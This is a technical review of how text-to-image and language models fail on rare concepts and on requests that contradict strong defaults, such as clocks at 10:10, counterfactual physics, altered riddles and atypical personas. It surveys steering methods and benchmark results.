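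Even without SeedSelect, about half of the model's pictures of rare ImageNet classes were correct, which is evidence that it had learned some of these concepts. But an average of 52% could mean that the model succeeds about half the time on every class, or always on half the classes and never on the rest. Only the classes where it sometimes succeeds fit the idea that the starting noise is the problem.

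The additional successes are harder to interpret because the search uses real photographs. It adjusts all 16,384 numbers in the starting noise for a 512-by-512-pixel picture, which could carry details from the photographs into the picture. Two other results suggest that these details don't fully explain the successes. When Samuel and colleagues added noise to the photographs and used them as starting points, without any search, accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes stayed at 52%. SeedSelect also produced poor pictures of concepts with only a few training examples, although photographs should have helped just as much with those. What the model had already learned therefore seems to limit what the search can find.

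A stricter test would repeat the search with a meaningless word in place of the concept's name. If the pictures were equally good, the model's knowledge of the name could not explain the success.

### Guiding the model with a common relative

*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) improved pictures of unusual combinations without reference photographs. When asked for flower-patterned animals, Stable Diffusion 3.0 did worse the rarer the animal was in LAION captions, but it could easily draw a flower-patterned bear, usually as a toy. Using "flower-patterned bear" as the prompt for a few early denoising steps and then returning to the original prompt made the pictures of other animals much more accurate.

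Their method, R2F, automates this:

1. A language model, GPT-4o by default, divides the prompt into objects and identifies the rare ones.
2. It keeps the unusual attribute but replaces the noun with something that fits it better. "A hairy frog" becomes "a hairy animal", and "a banana-shaped apple" becomes "a banana-shaped red object".
3. It rates how much fine detail the rare concept needs, from 1 to 5.
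4. In the early denoising steps, the image model receives the common prompt and the rare prompt alternately.
5. In the remaining steps, it receives only the original prompt.

The rating determines how long the alternation lasts. Out of 50 denoising steps, it lasts for 5 at level 1, which suits the banana-shaped apple, and 40 at level 5, which suits the hairy frog. Early steps largely determine a picture's overall shape and later ones its texture, so hair needs guidance for longer than a silhouette does. The process must then return to the original prompt, because when the researchers kept the common prompt until the end, the pictures resembled the common concept.

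A simplified mathematical model shows why a common related concept might help an image model produce a rare one. It represents each picture by two numbers, one for the attribute (how furry it is) and one for the object (which animal it shows). Correct pictures of a furry frog follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The image model's distribution for a furry frog has the same centre, but its standard deviation in the furriness direction is σ, which is much larger than 1. Its distribution for a furry dog has the correct spread, but the centre is a distance d away in the object direction because the animal is different.

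The denoising network follows the slope of the log-probability, known as the score, towards more probable pictures. R2F's theory combines the two scores, giving the frog a weight of α and the dog a weight of 1 − α. The squared distance between the resulting cloud and the correct one is

D² = (1 − α)² d² + (s − 1)², where s = σ / √((1 − α)σ² + α)

The first term is the cost of moving towards a dog, and the second is the remaining error in the spread. Without the dog, α is 1 and the distance is σ − 1. In the researchers' example, σ is 20 and d is 10, so the frog prompt alone gives a distance of 19. With α at 0.8, the first term is 4, the second is about 1.5, and the distance falls to about 2.3. Park and colleagues prove that some mixture is always better than the rare prompt alone if

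σ ≥ 1 + √(d² + 0.2)

A common relative therefore helps when the model is very uncertain about the rare concept and the relative isn't too far from it. But the theorem assumes that the model's pictures of a furry frog are already centred in the right place. If a stronger concept had displaced the furry frog, the centre would have moved towards ordinary frogs, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also can't show that a real model has learned the concept, because it assumes that the model has learned it, if only imprecisely.

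### Results on RareBench

To test R2F, Park and colleagues built RareBench, a set of 320 prompts in eight categories. For most categories, they used GPT-4o to generate unlikely combinations, and people selected the rarest and most interesting. The researchers assessed rarity with a language model, GPT-4, rather than by counting training pictures. GPT-4 classified 98% of RareBench prompts as containing a rare concept, compared with 17% of prompts in an older test, T2I-CompBench.

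GPT-4o also rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's average from 61.5 to 75.7. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the prompts to make them easier to draw without changing their meaning. The table shows the scores for prompts with one object.

| Category | Example | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | R2F |
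|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | A hairy frog | 49.4 | 64.4 | 89.4 |
| Shape | A banana-shaped apple | 76.3 | 65.6 | 79.4 |
| Texture | A tiger-striped lizard | 53.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 |
| Action | A yawning crab | 71.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| Complex | A rainbow elephant spitting fire | 65.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 |

Rewording the prompt is an especially clear test of what the model has learned because the model still generates the picture in the usual way from a single prompt. For actions, rewording worked better than R2F, so the model had learned to draw many of these scenes and the original wording was part of the problem. For shapes, rewording made the results worse. Some combinations, such as a violin with an axe-shaped body, were still very hard to generate after rewording but could be generated with R2F.

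R2F's success is also good evidence that the model could already produce these concepts, because the method adds only words, and the common prompt for a hairy frog doesn't describe a frog. The size of the improvement is less certain. Ten people who rated the same pictures gave Stable Diffusion 3.0 an average of 67.0 and R2F 73.7, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 14 in GPT-4o's ratings. The scores also include partial matches, so they don't show how many prompts went from failure to success.

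### ADAPT, CI-Diff and RADIANCE

R2F depends on GPT-4o's rating of detail, which can change when the same request is repeated. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the image model's attention instead. For each word, it records the highest attention the word receives from any part of the picture. This value starts high and falls as attention spreads out. When it drops below 0.025 for the relevant words, ADAPT treats that part of the picture as settled and replaces a common concept with its rare counterpart.

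ADAPT also changes how the model combines the two prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.0 uses a single list of numbers to summarise the whole prompt, alongside the representations of individual words. If r is the summary of the rare prompt and f that of the common one, ADAPT calculates

Δ = r − (r · f / |f|²) f

which removes everything in r that points in the same direction as f. With f = (1, 0) and r = (0.8, 0.6), for example, Δ is (0, 0.6). ADAPT adds some of Δ to the common summary, so the model receives steady guidance towards what is specific to the rare prompt. A similar calculation inside the attention layers strengthens the attribute alone, such as "made of steel".

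On RareBench, ADAPT scored 83.1, compared with 75.7 for R2F. In a separate study, 20 people also preferred its pictures. The size of its advantage depended on who or what wrote the common prompts. On single-object prompts, ADAPT averaged 86.0 and R2F 80.6 with common prompts from GPT-4o. The gap was wider with common prompts written by people (84.5 and 75.9, leaving out the complex category), but it nearly disappeared with those from a smaller Llama model (76.8 and 76.4). Lee and colleagues report failures when the common and rare prompts differ greatly in length or meaning.

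CI-Diff, the method in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, avoids a common relative with the same attribute. Its developers argue that such relatives bring in unwanted features. If "a bearded person" guides the drawing of a bearded apple, for instance, the apple may get a beard but lose its shape. CI-Diff instead compares the rare prompt with one for the ordinary object, such as "a hairy octopus" with "an octopus". At each step, it uses

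ε = ε_guided + s(ε_rare − ε_common)

where ε_guided is the usual noise prediction with classifier-free guidance and s sets the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets is what the word "hairy" changes, so CI-Diff amplifies that word without amplifying the octopus. CoDA does something similar for language models when it compares predictions with and without a neglected word.

A strong correction can distort the object. At s = 9, the octopus became extremely blurry. CI-Diff therefore makes a picture of the ordinary object, extracts its outline and uses the outline as a constraint during most of denoising. The outline is an additional input, but most of the improvement comes from the correction. Across the property, shape, texture and action categories, Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 78.0 on its own, 87.8 with the correction and 91.0 with the outline as well.

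The evidence that common relatives distort shapes is mixed. The CI-Diff paper shows examples such as a misshapen bicycle, and its automatic judge, Qwen2.5-VL, scored Stable Diffusion 3.0 lower on shape prompts with R2F (79.5) than without it (87.5). But volunteers in the same study rated R2F's pictures slightly higher in that category (75 compared with 73), and GPT-4o also rated R2F higher in Park and colleagues' tests. The choice of relative probably matters. Many of R2F's published examples use general ones such as "a hairless animal", which imply a less specific shape than "a bearded person" does.

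*RADIANCE* monitors the picture during generation and corrects it when either the object or the attribute starts to disappear. Before generation begins, the image model makes one picture of the ordinary object and one of the attribute. At each step, RADIANCE estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare it with both. If the attribute is fading during the early steps, RADIANCE strengthens the influence of the attribute picture and gives the object picture a negative weight to suppress it. If the object is fading, it does the reverse.

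RADIANCE doesn't try to maximise both similarities, because a picture can resemble both references and still be wrong. For "a zebra striped rock", a rock next to a patch of zebra stripes would resemble both. It gives the model the reference pictures through IP-Adapter, a separately trained component that lets a diffusion model use pictures as prompts. RADIANCE therefore doesn't strictly test an unchanged model, but its references contain only what the model could already draw.

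The next table compares average scores across RareBench's eight original categories.

| Method | Image model | Judge | Model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | GPT-4o | 61.5 | 75.7 |
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Qwen2.5-VL | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-4o | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| ADAPT | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | GPT-4o | 61.5 | 83.1 |
| CI-Diff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.1 | 88.4 |
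| RADIANCE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-4o | 75.9 | 84.7 |

The scores depend heavily on the judge. R2F improves Stable Diffusion 3.0's score by 14 points when GPT-4o is the judge but by less than 2 when Qwen2.5-VL is, so we can't tell from the table which of the newer methods is best. The scores also depend on the image model, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored as high on its own as version 3.0 did with R2F.

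*RADIANCE* also tested a steering method called InitNO, which optimises the starting noise using the model's own attention instead of reference photographs. It lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's average from 75.9 to 63.0. *RADIANCE* attributes the drop to differences in attention patterns between models, since InitNO was designed for an older version. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether suitable starting noise exists.

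### How many pictures a model needs

Steering can't help if the model has learned nothing about a concept. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artist's style, a number the paper calls the imitation threshold. Training many models on different numbers of pictures would have been too expensive, so the researchers used existing models. They compared people and artists who appeared more or less often in the training data, and looked for the point at which the generated pictures began to resemble the real ones. The threshold was between about 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model and the type of concept.

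A threshold can be consistent with the log-linear relation that Udandarao and colleagues found, in which performance rises gradually with frequency, if different concepts have different thresholds. Suppose one concept becomes recognisable at 200 pictures, another at 2,000 and a third at 20,000. Performance on each concept jumps at its threshold, so the average over the three rises in steps. With many concepts, the steps are small enough that the average appears to rise gradually.

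The threshold for faces also may not hold for objects. A particular person's face varies less than the appearance of pay phones or oxygen masks, so a model may need fewer examples to learn a face. Samuel and colleagues also counted mentions in captions, so a class with 5,000 mentions may have far fewer useful pictures. Verma and colleagues compared different people and artists, so factors other than frequency, such as how distinctive a face or style is, could have contributed to the differences.

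### Default images for unknown words

A model that doesn't recognise a word still has to produce a picture, and a study of Midjourney by Simonen and colleagues suggests that it falls back on a default image. They first wrote prompts that they expected Midjourney not to understand, and identified ten recurring pictures in the results. They then analysed more than 750,000 images made from other users' prompts, using a program to group images that looked alike and keep the groups whose prompts had little in common. They found that unrelated prompts from ordinary users also produce near-identical pictures.

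Such a picture is a sign that the word had little effect. If c₁ and c₂ are prompts with two different unknown words, then

p(x | c₁) ≈ p(x | c₂)

and changing one word to the other makes little difference to the result. In an override, by contrast, the prompt usually has some influence. An ordinary frog drawn for "a hairy frog" shows that the model understood at least the word "frog".

Default images still do not prove that a word was missing from the training data. Simonen and colleagues suggest that some words may have been in the data without evoking a strong visual image, as can happen with abstract terms. They could not check this because Midjourney's training data are not public. They also note that adding a familiar word usually moves the output from the default image towards the familiar concept, which then overshadows the unknown one. Most users write long prompts with many familiar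 words, so they may never see a default image even when part of the prompt has no effect.

### Unusual combinations and unfamiliar things

A hairy frog is an unusual combination of familiar parts. The model has learned each part from many pictures, so it only needs to be able to combine them. The success of R2F, ADAPT and rewording the prompt shows that Stable Diffusion often can, even when it fails on the original prompt. Such combinations are therefore usually better described as hard to reach than as never learned.

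An unfamiliar species or dish is different because its name may give no clue to its appearance. A model can't work out what an ocarina looks like from the word alone, so it has to learn the connection from pictures. If it has seen very few, the more likely explanation is that it never learned the concept. SeedSelect's poor results for extremely rare concepts support this, as does the failed attempt to generate an ocarina in Udandarao and colleagues' tests.

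Many rare concepts fall between these cases. Objects with thousands of caption mentions, such as pay phones, may be partly learned and appear only for some seeds. A combination can also include something the model hasn't learned. CI-Diff did poorly on prompts with abstract terms such as "aura", because it can only strengthen attributes that the model already depicts in some form. Relations between objects are another possible gap, since captions seldom describe them. ADAPT did raise the score for prompts with relations from 51.2 to 75.0, but those prompts also contain unusual attributes. In "a thorny snake is coiling around a star-shaped drum", better thorns would improve the score even if the snake still lay beside the drum.

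If a model hasn't learned the word "okapi", a user can sometimes get around this by describing the animal in familiar terms, such as "a brown animal with a giraffe-like head and striped hindquarters". But the description also evokes giraffes and zebras, which the unfamiliar name did not, so the model may draw one of those instead.

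## Whether models follow instructions that contradict a strong default

A model that draws a giraffe when asked for an okapi may never have learned what an okapi looks like. Lack of knowledge is a less plausible explanation when a model draws a clock showing the wrong time, because clocks are common in photographs and work the same way at every time of day. The requested time also determines where both hands should point, so it is easy to check whether the model followed the prompt.

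### Requests with a checkable answer

Faithfulness can be a matter of opinion. People may disagree about whether a picture shows a cosy room, for example. A request has a checkable answer if a rule fixed in advance can determine whether the output meets it. For these requests, each output is faithful, an override or some other error, so

faithful share + override share + other errors = 1

If few outputs follow the instruction, that doesn't show that the default caused the failures, because the model may have failed in some other way. A study therefore has to count how often the default appears as well as how often the model succeeds.

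### Three clocks in every picture

Cazzaniga counted both in October 2026, using 52 image models available on a commercial platform called Magnific. Every prompt described three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The description of the clocks and the scene stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed:

- In the first condition, the prompt named no time.
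- In the second, it gave the times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.
- In the third, it described the hands in words, for example with a minute hand that "points exactly at the 7".
- In the fourth, it combined these words with a simple drawing of three dials showing the right times.

All 52 models received the prompt without a time. The 20 models that Cazzaniga classed as current also received the other prompts, except for two that could not accept a drawing. Each of these 20 produced nine images per condition, covering three kinds of clock and three orders of the times. Cazzaniga kept the image from each request without selecting the best.

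Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read the clocks from copies of the images with random file names. They had no information about which model had made an image, what time the prompt had requested or what the study was about. They reported the position of each hand, and fixed rules then classified the dial. A dial was correct if the minute hand was within 5 minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours. The two sets of readings gave the same classification for 96% of dials, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. Nobody has checked a random sample of the dials on which the readers agreed, so some shared mistakes may remain.

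When the prompt named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images from the 52 models. The results for the 20 current models were:

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Naming a time moved most clocks away from 10:10, but often to another wrong time. When prompts gave the time in digits, 43% of individual dials were correct, 25% showed 10:10 and 32% had another error, such as swapped hands. The 10:10 default made up 44% of the wrong dials. With a stricter tolerance of 2.5 minutes and 0.3 hours, 19% of the images requested in digits were fully correct.

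Describing the hands in words did not help. It changed the share of fully correct images by −4 percentage points compared with digits (95% confidence interval −10 to +1). Adding the drawing raised the share by 37 points over digits in the models that accepted one. Some of the clocks also took on the drawing's flat, plain look, and a simpler dial may be easier to draw or read. On a second platform, 12 of the same models gave similar results, with 54% of images fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing.

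### Differences between models

If every model got each dial right 43% of the time, independently of the other two, all three would be right in 8% of images. The actual figure was 34% because some models nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed. The table shows eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time named | Correct images, digits | Correct images, words | Correct images, words and drawing |
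|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
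| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time correctly from text alone, and repeated this on the second platform. Some image generators can therefore do this task. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro drew every dial at 10:10, whatever time was requested, in all three conditions that did not include a drawing.

The strength of a model's default did not determine whether it followed the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro drew almost every clock at 10:10 when the prompt named no time, but drew the requested time in all nine images when the prompt gave it in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 by default, but never got all three requested times right from text, so a 10:10 default probably did not cause most of its failures. Nine images per condition are too few to rank the models precisely, but the differences between the best and worst models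 are too large to be chance.

MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct clock images to nine out of nine when it received a drawing of the hand positions. It can therefore draw times other than 10:10, at least with such a drawing.

### The right time in print and the wrong time on the hands

Cazzaniga's pilot study used an earlier version of the digits prompt. Six of the pilot images show the requested time printed on the clock but the hands at 10:10. One image from Seedream 4 4K shows three watches with 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in their date windows and all the hands at 10:10. Cazzaniga concludes that the model processed the time as a string of characters but did not convert it into hand positions.

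These images show that the digits influenced the picture, so the text encoder had not lost them. They are weaker evidence that the model represented the digits as a time, because an image model can copy characters from a prompt without connecting them to anything else in the picture. Only six of the 152 readable images were like this.

The description in words specified which numeral each hand should point to or fall between, but 22% of the dials still showed 10:10. This suggests that converting digits into hand positions was not the only obstacle. Another may be that captions rarely describe spatial relations, as Kamath and colleagues found. A caption for a watch advertisement probably names the watch but doesn't describe the position of its hands.

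### Which times generated clocks show most often

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, counted which times appear most often in generated clocks. For four models, the most common time was 10:10:

| Model | Images | Readable clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
| FLUX.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |
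| FLUX.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 47.0% |

The prompts requested a range of times, so these percentages mostly measure how often the models drew 10:10 when asked for a different time. They don't show how often the models would draw 10:10 if the prompt didn't specify a time.

In their main test, Güzelant and colleagues asked four older open models (FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5) for clocks showing each of the 48 quarter-hours in 20 styles. Both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position in under 1% of the clocks. This is a strict standard, since the minute hand moves 6 degrees in one minute. But a clock set to a random minute would meet it about 0.4% of the time, because only the requested minute and its two neighbours would pass, out of 720. The hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, which is the error expected if their positions were unrelated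 to the requested time.

The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,400 clock images that covered nearly every minute of the dial. Times near 10:10 were less common than average in this set. When the prompts gave the time as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. When the researchers replaced the text with a numerical representation of the hands' angles, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic reader judged the clocks. They encoded each angle θ as

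(sin θ, cos θ)

so that 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are almost the same direction, have almost the same representation.

So balancing the training images was not enough to make this model follow a written time. But the version that used angles also learned which part of the picture each hand belonged in, and without that training its accuracy was only about 10%. The text encoder also stayed fixed throughout. More extensive training might have taught the model to follow written times, since the GPT 2.5 models can set clocks from them.

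The same four open models had a similar problem with fractions. When the prompt asked for part of a pizza or another round object, they often drew the object whole or with a conventional slice missing. About 20% of the images were within 0.1 of the requested fraction, compared with about 19% expected from choosing fractions at random.

### Pictures that break the laws of nature

Clocks test only one default. Lei, Pu and colleagues built a broader test, CF-World, for *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026). The title refers to Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that learns to expect food whenever the farmer arrives, until the day the farmer comes to kill it. The test has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts:

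1. The factual prompt describes a scene that follows the usual laws.
2. The explicit counterfactual prompt changes a law and describes what the picture should show as a result.
3. The implicit counterfactual prompt changes the law in the same way but leaves the model to work out the result.

In a made-up example, the factual prompt might describe an apple that has just come loose from a branch. The explicit prompt would add that gravity points upwards and the apple is rising, while the implicit prompt would add only that gravity points upwards. The explicit prompt is the closest to a request for 2:35 because it states what should appear.

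Two vision-language models scored the pictures from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores from Gemini 3 Pro for the four closed models and two of the ten open ones.

| Model | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
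| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

All 14 models scored lower on explicit counterfactual prompts than on factual ones. Scores fell by 0.16 to 0.23 for the closed models and by 0.35 to 0.48 for the open ones. Nano Banana Pro had the highest scores in this test but drew almost no correct sets of clocks on Magnific, so a model that can override some defaults can't necessarily override others.

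The scoring method makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is. If a model's factual picture scores below 0.5, its counterfactual pictures for that scenario score zero. The second judge, Qwen3-VL, also had instructions to look for flaws in counterfactual pictures but to give factual pictures high scores despite minor flaws. Gemini's instructions were more similar for the two kinds of picture, so its scores are better for comparing them.

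Lei and colleagues suggest that strong knowledge of the real world can make it harder for a model to generate counterfactual pictures. Qwen-Image scored slightly higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts but lower on explicit counterfactual ones when Qwen3-VL was the judge. But the closed models scored highest on both kinds of prompt, so this trade-off doesn't seem to be general.

### Learned defaults or harder scenes

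A model can fail to draw a counterfactual scene because it draws the ordinary scene instead, or because the counterfactual one is hard to draw. A CF-World score does not distinguish these failures, so Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the ten open models, with Qwen3-VL as the judge.

In the rules test, the models had to apply real and altered rules to simple symbols, which are easy to draw. The average score was 0.38 for real rules and 0.33 for altered ones. FLUX.2-dev scored almost the same on both (0.53 and 0.52). The models followed even the real rules poorly, so learned defaults can't explain most of their difficulty.

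Another test, which required no rules, compared ordinary pairs of concepts with 113 unusual pairs from *Lost in Translation*, the source of the "tea cup of iced coke" example. Average scores were about 0.97 for the ordinary pairs and 0.85 for the unusual ones. This is better evidence that familiarity has an effect, although the unusual pairs may also be harder to arrange in one picture.

In the remaining test, the researchers replaced the names of important objects or attributes in the explicit counterfactual prompts with descriptions. If a model strongly associates the word "lemon" with yellow, describing the fruit instead might make it easier to get a blue one. Scores rose in every model, but only by 0.04 on average. FLUX.2-dev rose from 0.42 to 0.51. With the same judge, the average drop from factual to explicit counterfactual prompts was 0.46, so the rewording recovered about a twelfth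 of it. Some gains were only 0.01 or 0.02, which is no larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

The gain from rewording probably understates the effect of defaults, because a description can evoke the same ordinary object as the name does. But this gain and the poor results on real rules together suggest that much of the drop in CF-World comes from the difficulty of the scenes.

The clock study gives a clearer answer because hands at 2:35 are no harder to draw than hands at 10:10. Even there, the default 10:10 appeared in fewer than half of the wrong dials. Cazzaniga did not test how often the models succeed when the prompt asks for 10:10 in digits, which would have been a useful baseline. Dai and colleagues' study of Qwen-Image had such a baseline, because its prompts asked for the stereotyped attribute as well as its opposite.

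### A full glass of wine

Cazzaniga mentions the full wine glass as another case where written instructions sometimes fail to change the default. It is harder to score than a clock because "a full glass of wine" is ambiguous. It can mean an ordinary serving rather than a half measure, which people normally pour well below the rim, or it can literally mean a glass filled to the rim.

Precise wording in a test prompt can make it clear whether an image follows the prompt. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) shows closed image models failing on prompts about the states of objects, including "The cup is filled to the brim with hot coffee" and "The glass is filled with orange juice." The first prompt specifies how full the cup should be, but people could disagree about how high the juice should be in the second.

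Faithfulness should therefore mean agreement with what the user most probably wanted, which is not always the literal meaning of the words. Suppose that 95% of people who ask for a picture of a glass of wine want an ordinary serving and 5% want it filled to the brim. People who want an ordinary serving have little reason to write "full", so suppose that 2% of them do, compared with 80% of those who want a brimming glass. Then 1.9% of all requests come from people who write "full" but want an ordinary serving, and 4% come from people who write "full" and want a brimming glass. When a request says "full", the literal reading is therefore about twice as likely as the ordinary one, even though only 5% of people want a brimming glass.

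The result depends on using the right starting probabilities. If one in 1,000 photographs of wine shows a brimming glass, and a model uses that figure in place of the 5%, the same calculation gives the literal reading a probability of only 4%. But how often people photograph something is a poor guide to how often they ask an image generator for it.

The default is the better reading of a prompt when it fits a common meaning of the user's words and the rest of the prompt supports that meaning. For example, "A waiter brings her a full glass of wine" probably describes an ordinary serving. The default is wrong when the prompt says "to the brim", or when the user has already received an ordinary serving and asks for a fuller glass. A model that draws the same level of wine for all these prompts isn't interpreting them, even if some of its pictures are right. A prompt for a clock at 2:35 doesn't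 have this ambiguity, because "2:35" has no common meaning that fits hands at 10:10.

### Famous riddles with one detail changed

Language models make a similar mistake when a question resembles a famous riddle. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, the timing needs no trick to explain it.

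Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 pairs of this kind. They asked nine language models each question ten times and gave 100 people six questions each. The models answered 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered ones correctly. People answered 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered ones correctly.

On altered riddles, 91% of the models' errors involved an unnecessary trick, which amounts to about 45% of all their answers to those riddles. This is an upper limit on the override rate, because the researchers recorded whether an answer used a trick, not whether it matched the original riddle's answer. The wording may also have encouraged tricks, since many of the altered questions still ended with "How is this possible?"

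The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the originals by giving them the first 40% of each riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which fits crowding out.

Memorisation doesn't always lead to the error, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude solved 35% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86%. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply when users turn it on.

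The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to resist. People do make this kind of mistake with familiar material. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this mistake with language models' answers to an altered riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies and the surgeon turns out to be his mother. When the prompt says instead that the mother died, models still answer that the surgeon is the mother.

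Extended reasoning gives models a chance to notice that a familiar puzzle has been changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60% of them, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed 3 that GPT-4o solved. But the two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. For five smaller open models, prompts that prohibited outside knowledge and unsupported assumptions raised accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

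A model can also detect the change and then reinterpret or dismiss it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which is about a growing population of rabbits. The prompt said that the rabbits were permanently infertile, but a reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. In another case, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi and dismissed the statement as a typing error.

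To separate these cases from simple oversight, the researchers measured

correct answers that registered the changed condition / all answers that registered it

On competition mathematics problems with a changed condition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct registered the change in 76% of its answers, and 59% of those were correct. QwQ-32B, a related model trained for long reasoning, registered the change more often (82%), but only 49% of those answers were correct. The margins of error are about 7 or 8 percentage points, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. But about half of the answers that registered the change were wrong.

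Correcting a supposed typing error is sometimes reasonable. Someone who misquotes a famous riddle may want the famous answer, just as someone who writes "a full glass of wine" may want an ordinary serving. The prompt that ruled out the Tower of Hanoi left no such doubt, because a person is unlikely to accidentally write a whole sentence naming a puzzle and rejecting it.

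## What the bias does to requests about minority people, languages and cultures

Defaults about people, languages and cultures affect users less evenly than a default such as drawing clocks at 10:10, because some users have to override them far more often than others. A novelist who writes dialogue in Egyptian Arabic, for example, may have to steer a language model away from standard Arabic in every scene.

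### Rare, minority and atypical

A *minority request*, whoever makes it, is a request for something that is rare in the training data compared with a common alternative. It doesn't have to be about a minority of the population. For example, most of the more than 400 million Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in daily life, but formal writing and education use Modern Standard Arabic. A dialect may therefore be rare in the training data even if nearly everyone in a city speaks it.

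Belonging to a minority also doesn't make someone atypical. Mormons are a small share of Americans, but a Mormon who holds the usual Mormon views is a typical Mormon. By contrast, a liberal view is atypical of a conservative American, even though conservatives are neither a small minority nor rare in the training data.

Many people are atypical in some respect. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that, in a US survey, 44.5% of people who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Each of those beliefs can still be unusual. For example, if 6% of conservatives held each of ten liberal beliefs, independently of the others, about 46% would hold at least one.

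A stereotype can even work against a request for someone from the majority. The study by Dai and colleagues includes a White person sprinting on a track as one of its contrary requests, because its source material links speed and athleticism with Black people.

### Personas with unexpected views

Liu, Diab and Fried tested whether language models could write from the point of view of people with unexpected opinions. Each persona combined a group, such as political liberals, with a stance on an issue. The researchers called a persona incongruous if people in the group took that stance less often than people in the opposite group:

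P(stance | group) < P(stance | opposite group)

A stance can be incongruous for a group even when most of the group holds it. If 60% of men and 80% of women agree with a statement, agreeing is incongruous for men.

The researchers chose 20 stances each on politics, race and gender, favouring those that divided the groups most. Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or its opposite. Its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,200. The table shows how often the statements supported the requested stance.

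| Topic | Stance alone | Stance with the expected group | Stance with the unexpected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap between expected and unexpected groups is 9.7 percentage points. As the first column shows, models could usually argue for a stance when the prompt named no group. Naming the expected group changed little, but naming the unexpected group made them switch sides more often, even though the prompt still stated the stance. This fits crowding out, because the models could already produce the requested opinion.

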